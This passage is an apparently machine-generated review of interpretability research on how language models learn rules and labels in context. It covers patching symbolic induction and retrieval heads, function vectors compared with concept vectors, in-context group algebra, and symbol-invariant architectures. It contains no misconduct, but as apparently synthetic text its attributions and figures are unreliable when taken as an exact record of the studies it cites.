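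The same heads usually remained the most important as examples were added, but their effect grew. The patching score of the main symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 after one example to 7.4 after ten, and that of the main retrieval head rose from 1.3 to 7.0. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, but the ranking of the leading heads was less stable in Qwen 3 4B.

Wessel then took the activity of these heads from prompts with ten examples and patched it into prompts with one example or none. The table gives Gemma's accuracy.

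| Prompt | Pattern | Unpatched (%) | Patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | ABA | 17 | 88 |
| One example | ABB | 57 | 93 |
| No examples | ABA | 1 | 56 |
| No examples | ABB | 8 | 73 |

With no examples, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads made the same two-token prompt lead to either answer, depending on which pattern the patched activity came from. Patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 18 per cent on ABA, so the patch was not simply inserting the answer. The circuit must therefore be in the weights before the model sees any examples, and the examples supply its input.

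If ABA and ABB were the only possible rules, the single example "lamp river lamp" would identify the rule with certainty, because ABB cannot produce it. Gemma's 17 per cent is far below the 100 per cent this would justify. The model may reasonably give some probability to many other continuations of such odd text, or its circuit may respond too weakly to the evidence. The patching results are compatible with either explanation.

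Wessel's most useful test for relabelling used donor prompts with the same rule but entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the symbolic induction heads into prompts with one ABA example gave 83 per cent accuracy whether or not the tokens matched. In Gemma, the patch with different tokens had 69 per cent of the effect of the matched one, and in Qwen about half. The signal for the rule is therefore almost independent of the tokens in Llama, but partly tied to them in Gemma and Qwen. These results don't directly measure the size of a relabelling gap, because a model normally gets the rule from examples in the same prompt, where the tokens always match.

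### Tokens with no fixed meaning

A network can also be trained on tokens that have no fixed meaning, so that it has to infer their meaning from each sequence. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with finite groups. A finite group is a limited set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as adding hours on a clock face. The network reads facts such as "kb = i" and predicts the answers to new problems. The researchers randomly assigned the elements to 16 letters for every sequence, so "k" might be one hour in one sequence and seven hours in the next.

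A four-layer transformer learned this almost perfectly, and it also solved problems from eight-element groups excluded from its training data. Todd and colleagues built test sets to find out how.

| Method | Example | Accuracy with 50 facts (%) | Accuracy with 100 facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated fact | "kc = f" gives the answer to "kc" | 100 | 100 |
| Copying a reversed fact | "ck = f" suggests the answer to "kc" | 98 | 99 |
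| Recognising the identity element | "dc = c" shows that "dp" is "p" | 99 | 100 |
| Cancellation | "xb = g" rules out "g" as the answer to "xy" | 97 | 92 |
| Combining facts by associativity | Several facts together give a new product | 60 | 57 |

These methods all use relations between letters, and none requires knowing in advance what a letter means. A single head did most of the copying. Patching its output into sequences where copying was impossible raised the probability of the target letter by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. Copying the answer from a reversed fact can be wrong in groups where order matters, but the head usually promoted the copied letter anyway. Renaming the letters would not remove this error, because it doesn't depend on which letter is involved.

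Networks trained on arithmetic with fixed symbols solve it differently. According to Todd and colleagues, earlier work found that such networks store numerical properties in the tokens' vectors, arranged in wave-like patterns. This is efficient when "7" always means seven, but useless when its meaning changes with every sequence. Whether a network relies on token identity or on relations between tokens therefore seems to depend a lot on which approach works on its training data.

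### Finding the answer and naming it

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that language models answer classification prompts in two steps. In their account, an inference function first computes the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, and a verbalization function then converts it into the label words used in the prompt.

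Tao and colleagues tested this by moving a vector from one run of the model into another. The first prompt asked whether one sentence follows from another, with the labels "true" and "false". The second had a different test question and used "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". They chose pairs of prompts where the model answered "true" to the first and "dog" to the second. They then took the vector at the last position in a middle layer of the first run and put it into the same layer of the second. If the vector holds an answer independent of the labels, the model should output "cat", which it gave in neither original run.

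In the 28-layer Gemma 7B, the result depended on the layer at which Tao and colleagues made the switch. Up to layer 17, the output mostly stayed "dog", so the vector did not yet contain a usable answer. In layers 18 to 20, nearly all label sets gave the combined answer at least 70 per cent of the time. After that, the output gradually shifted to "true", because the network had already determined its output word. They found similar patterns in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and also on film reviews and news topics.

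This is good evidence that the model shares some computation between label sets. If it infers the class in the same way for "positive" and "foo", a preference for familiar labels may arise mostly when it chooses the word. Gao's finding that the preference for a word's usual meaning does not come from the parts of the network that read the examples is consistent with this. But Tao and colleagues generally kept only cases where the model's accuracy was above 70 per cent, so their results provide little evidence about prompts on which a change of labels makes the model fail. They also recorded only the chosen word, so they would miss cases where a swap changed that word's probability but not the choice.

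### Tasks and formats

The evidence for separation is weaker when the layout or language also changes. Much of this evidence concerns function vectors, which researchers make by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding a function vector to the network's activity on another prompt can make the model perform the task. Wessel used this method to raise Gemma's accuracy on ABA patterns from 1 to 86 per cent when the prompt contained no examples, but accuracy rose only to 13 per cent with the retrieval heads switched off.

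In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a function vector represents the task itself. They used seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination on two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (they had almost no direction in common) when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. But in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 (the maximum is 1), even across relations.

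Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, even if the format differed. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lay in similar layers to the function-vector heads but barely overlapped with them. The top five heads for each kind of vector had none in common in any of the four models, and the top 100 had only 6 in common in Llama 3.1 70B.

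Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors on prompts that mixed two tasks, first antonyms and then French translations. One prompt ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to the start of the French translation and 2 per cent to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector for antonyms.

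| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

So the function vector contains the format along with the relation. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the next token in a multiple-choice prompt should be a bracket, and a network that ignored the format would predict it badly. It would be more troubling if a model learned a relation less well in one format because the heads that drive its answers don't pass learned information to the other heads. The experiments don't show how often this happens.

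These results also seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. The findings probably differ because Yang and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the layout fixed, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout or the language. A head can depend very little on which words fill a pattern and still depend heavily on how the prompt presents it.

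### What patching can miss

Patching shows that a component can change an answer, but it does not fully explain how names affect predictions. It compares two prompts and finds only the parts of the network that differ between them. As Wessel points out, heads that serve ABA and ABB equally would not show up, which may be why the patched accuracy of 88 per cent was below the 99 per cent Gemma reached with ten real examples. Added vectors can also be far stronger than normal activity. Wessel multiplied the function vectors by 25 before adding them, so their success shows what later layers can use, but not necessarily what they usually receive.

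A network may contain information that doesn't depend on format while relying mainly on information that does. Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors were more stable across formats than function vectors, but had minimal effect on prompts without examples. When they patched activity from one format into another, they again found the heads for function vectors and not those for concept vectors.

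For relabelling, the most important limitation is that these studies average over random choices of tokens. A circuit that scores 7 with half of the tokens and 3 with the others has the same average as a circuit that scores 5 with every token. Yang and colleagues also calculated their patching scores from 20 prompts per set, all of which the model had answered correctly. A more direct study would rename the tokens in one prompt, measure the relabelling gap, and patch each group of heads in turn to see which patch removes the gap.

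### Where the circuits come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to see what makes a network represent roles separately from tokens. Their standard model, a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, read one complete example and the first two tokens of a second, and had to predict the third.

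They averaged the network's activity at the third token over many ABA examples, did the same for ABB examples built from the same tokens, and took the difference between the averages. If the network represents the rule in the same way for all tokens, adding this difference to the activity on a new ABA prompt should make the network treat it as ABB. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts on which the answer changed to the one the opposite rule requires.

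They varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate (%) | More diverse data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200 | Near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0 | None | 98 |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100 |
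| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

The second row is the closest to an asymmetric prior. When every token was tied to a role, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A token's identity was then a reliable clue to its role, which a network could use and a Bayesian predictor with the same training data would use. All these networks were accurate on new prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a 100-token vocabulary and fully tied roles failed.

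With larger vocabularies, however, networks handled reversed roles at every level of bias. The 98 per cent in the table probably comes from such a vocabulary, since the flip rate with 100 tokens and two rules was only 5 per cent even without ties. If so, a network can have a flip rate near zero and still answer correctly after a reversal. The flip rate detects only one way of representing a rule, and a network that lacks it may not depend on names.

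The results for vocabulary size are perhaps more surprising, because no token was tied to a role in these data, so they were symmetric whether there were 50 tokens or 10,000. With 50 tokens, the networks first found a solution based on simple token statistics, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. Symmetric data are therefore not enough for a network to learn this kind of representation quickly. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming symmetric starting weights and training on the exact expected loss.

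The architecture mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for handling symbols, such as the separate vectors that attention uses for matching and for copying. The flip rate remained 100 per cent in two modified versions and was about 90 per cent in a third, which replaced the usual comparison of vectors with a small learned network. A plain feed-forward network without attention also reached 100 per cent in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

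The same pattern appeared in a task where the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate from 100 to 44 per cent. The networks were small, though, and only partly reproduced the circuit in large language models. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule by a different method.

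If the result carries over to language models, they should handle tokens that fill many roles in ordinary text, such as single letters and variable names, more evenly than words with one dominant use. In most reviews, "positive" goes with praise and "negative" with complaint, so training does little to make a model separate the role of these labels from the words themselves.

### Building the symmetry in

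A designer can also guarantee the symmetry instead of relying on varied data. The symbol-invariant transformer of Işık and Li runs one copy of its computation, called a stream, for each interchangeable token. The expression "x + y" becomes "this + other" in the stream for x and "other + this" in the stream for y. The vectors for "this" and "other" are the same in every stream. All streams use the same weights and exchange information by averaging. The network takes the score for x from the stream for x and averages the scores of fixed tokens such as "+" over all streams.

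Swapping the names x and y only swaps the two streams. Neither the shared weights nor the average depends on the order of the streams, so the output is the same apart from the names. This holds for any training data and any starting weights, because the network has no separate vectors for x and y that could diverge. For the same reason, it can accept new variables after training. Işık and Li report that the network beat GPT-5.2 at generating examples that satisfy formulas about sequences of events.

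The guarantee requires more computation, since a formula with ten variables needs ten streams. EquiTabPFN, which builds in the same kind of symmetry for class numbers, also needed several times as much computation as the ordinary network. Someone also has to specify which tokens are interchangeable. That is easy in logic, where the variables are known, but hard in English, where "bar" may be an arbitrary label in one prompt and a place to drink in the next.

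The network also loses the information in the names. For example, a variable name such as "total" no longer helps it predict the next line of code. Lexinvariant models lose the most, since they start each text with no information about what any word means. For the film reviews, one could safely treat "dreb" and "sulp" as interchangeable. Doing the same with "positive" and "negative" would close the relabelling gap, but the model would then need examples to learn which word means praise.
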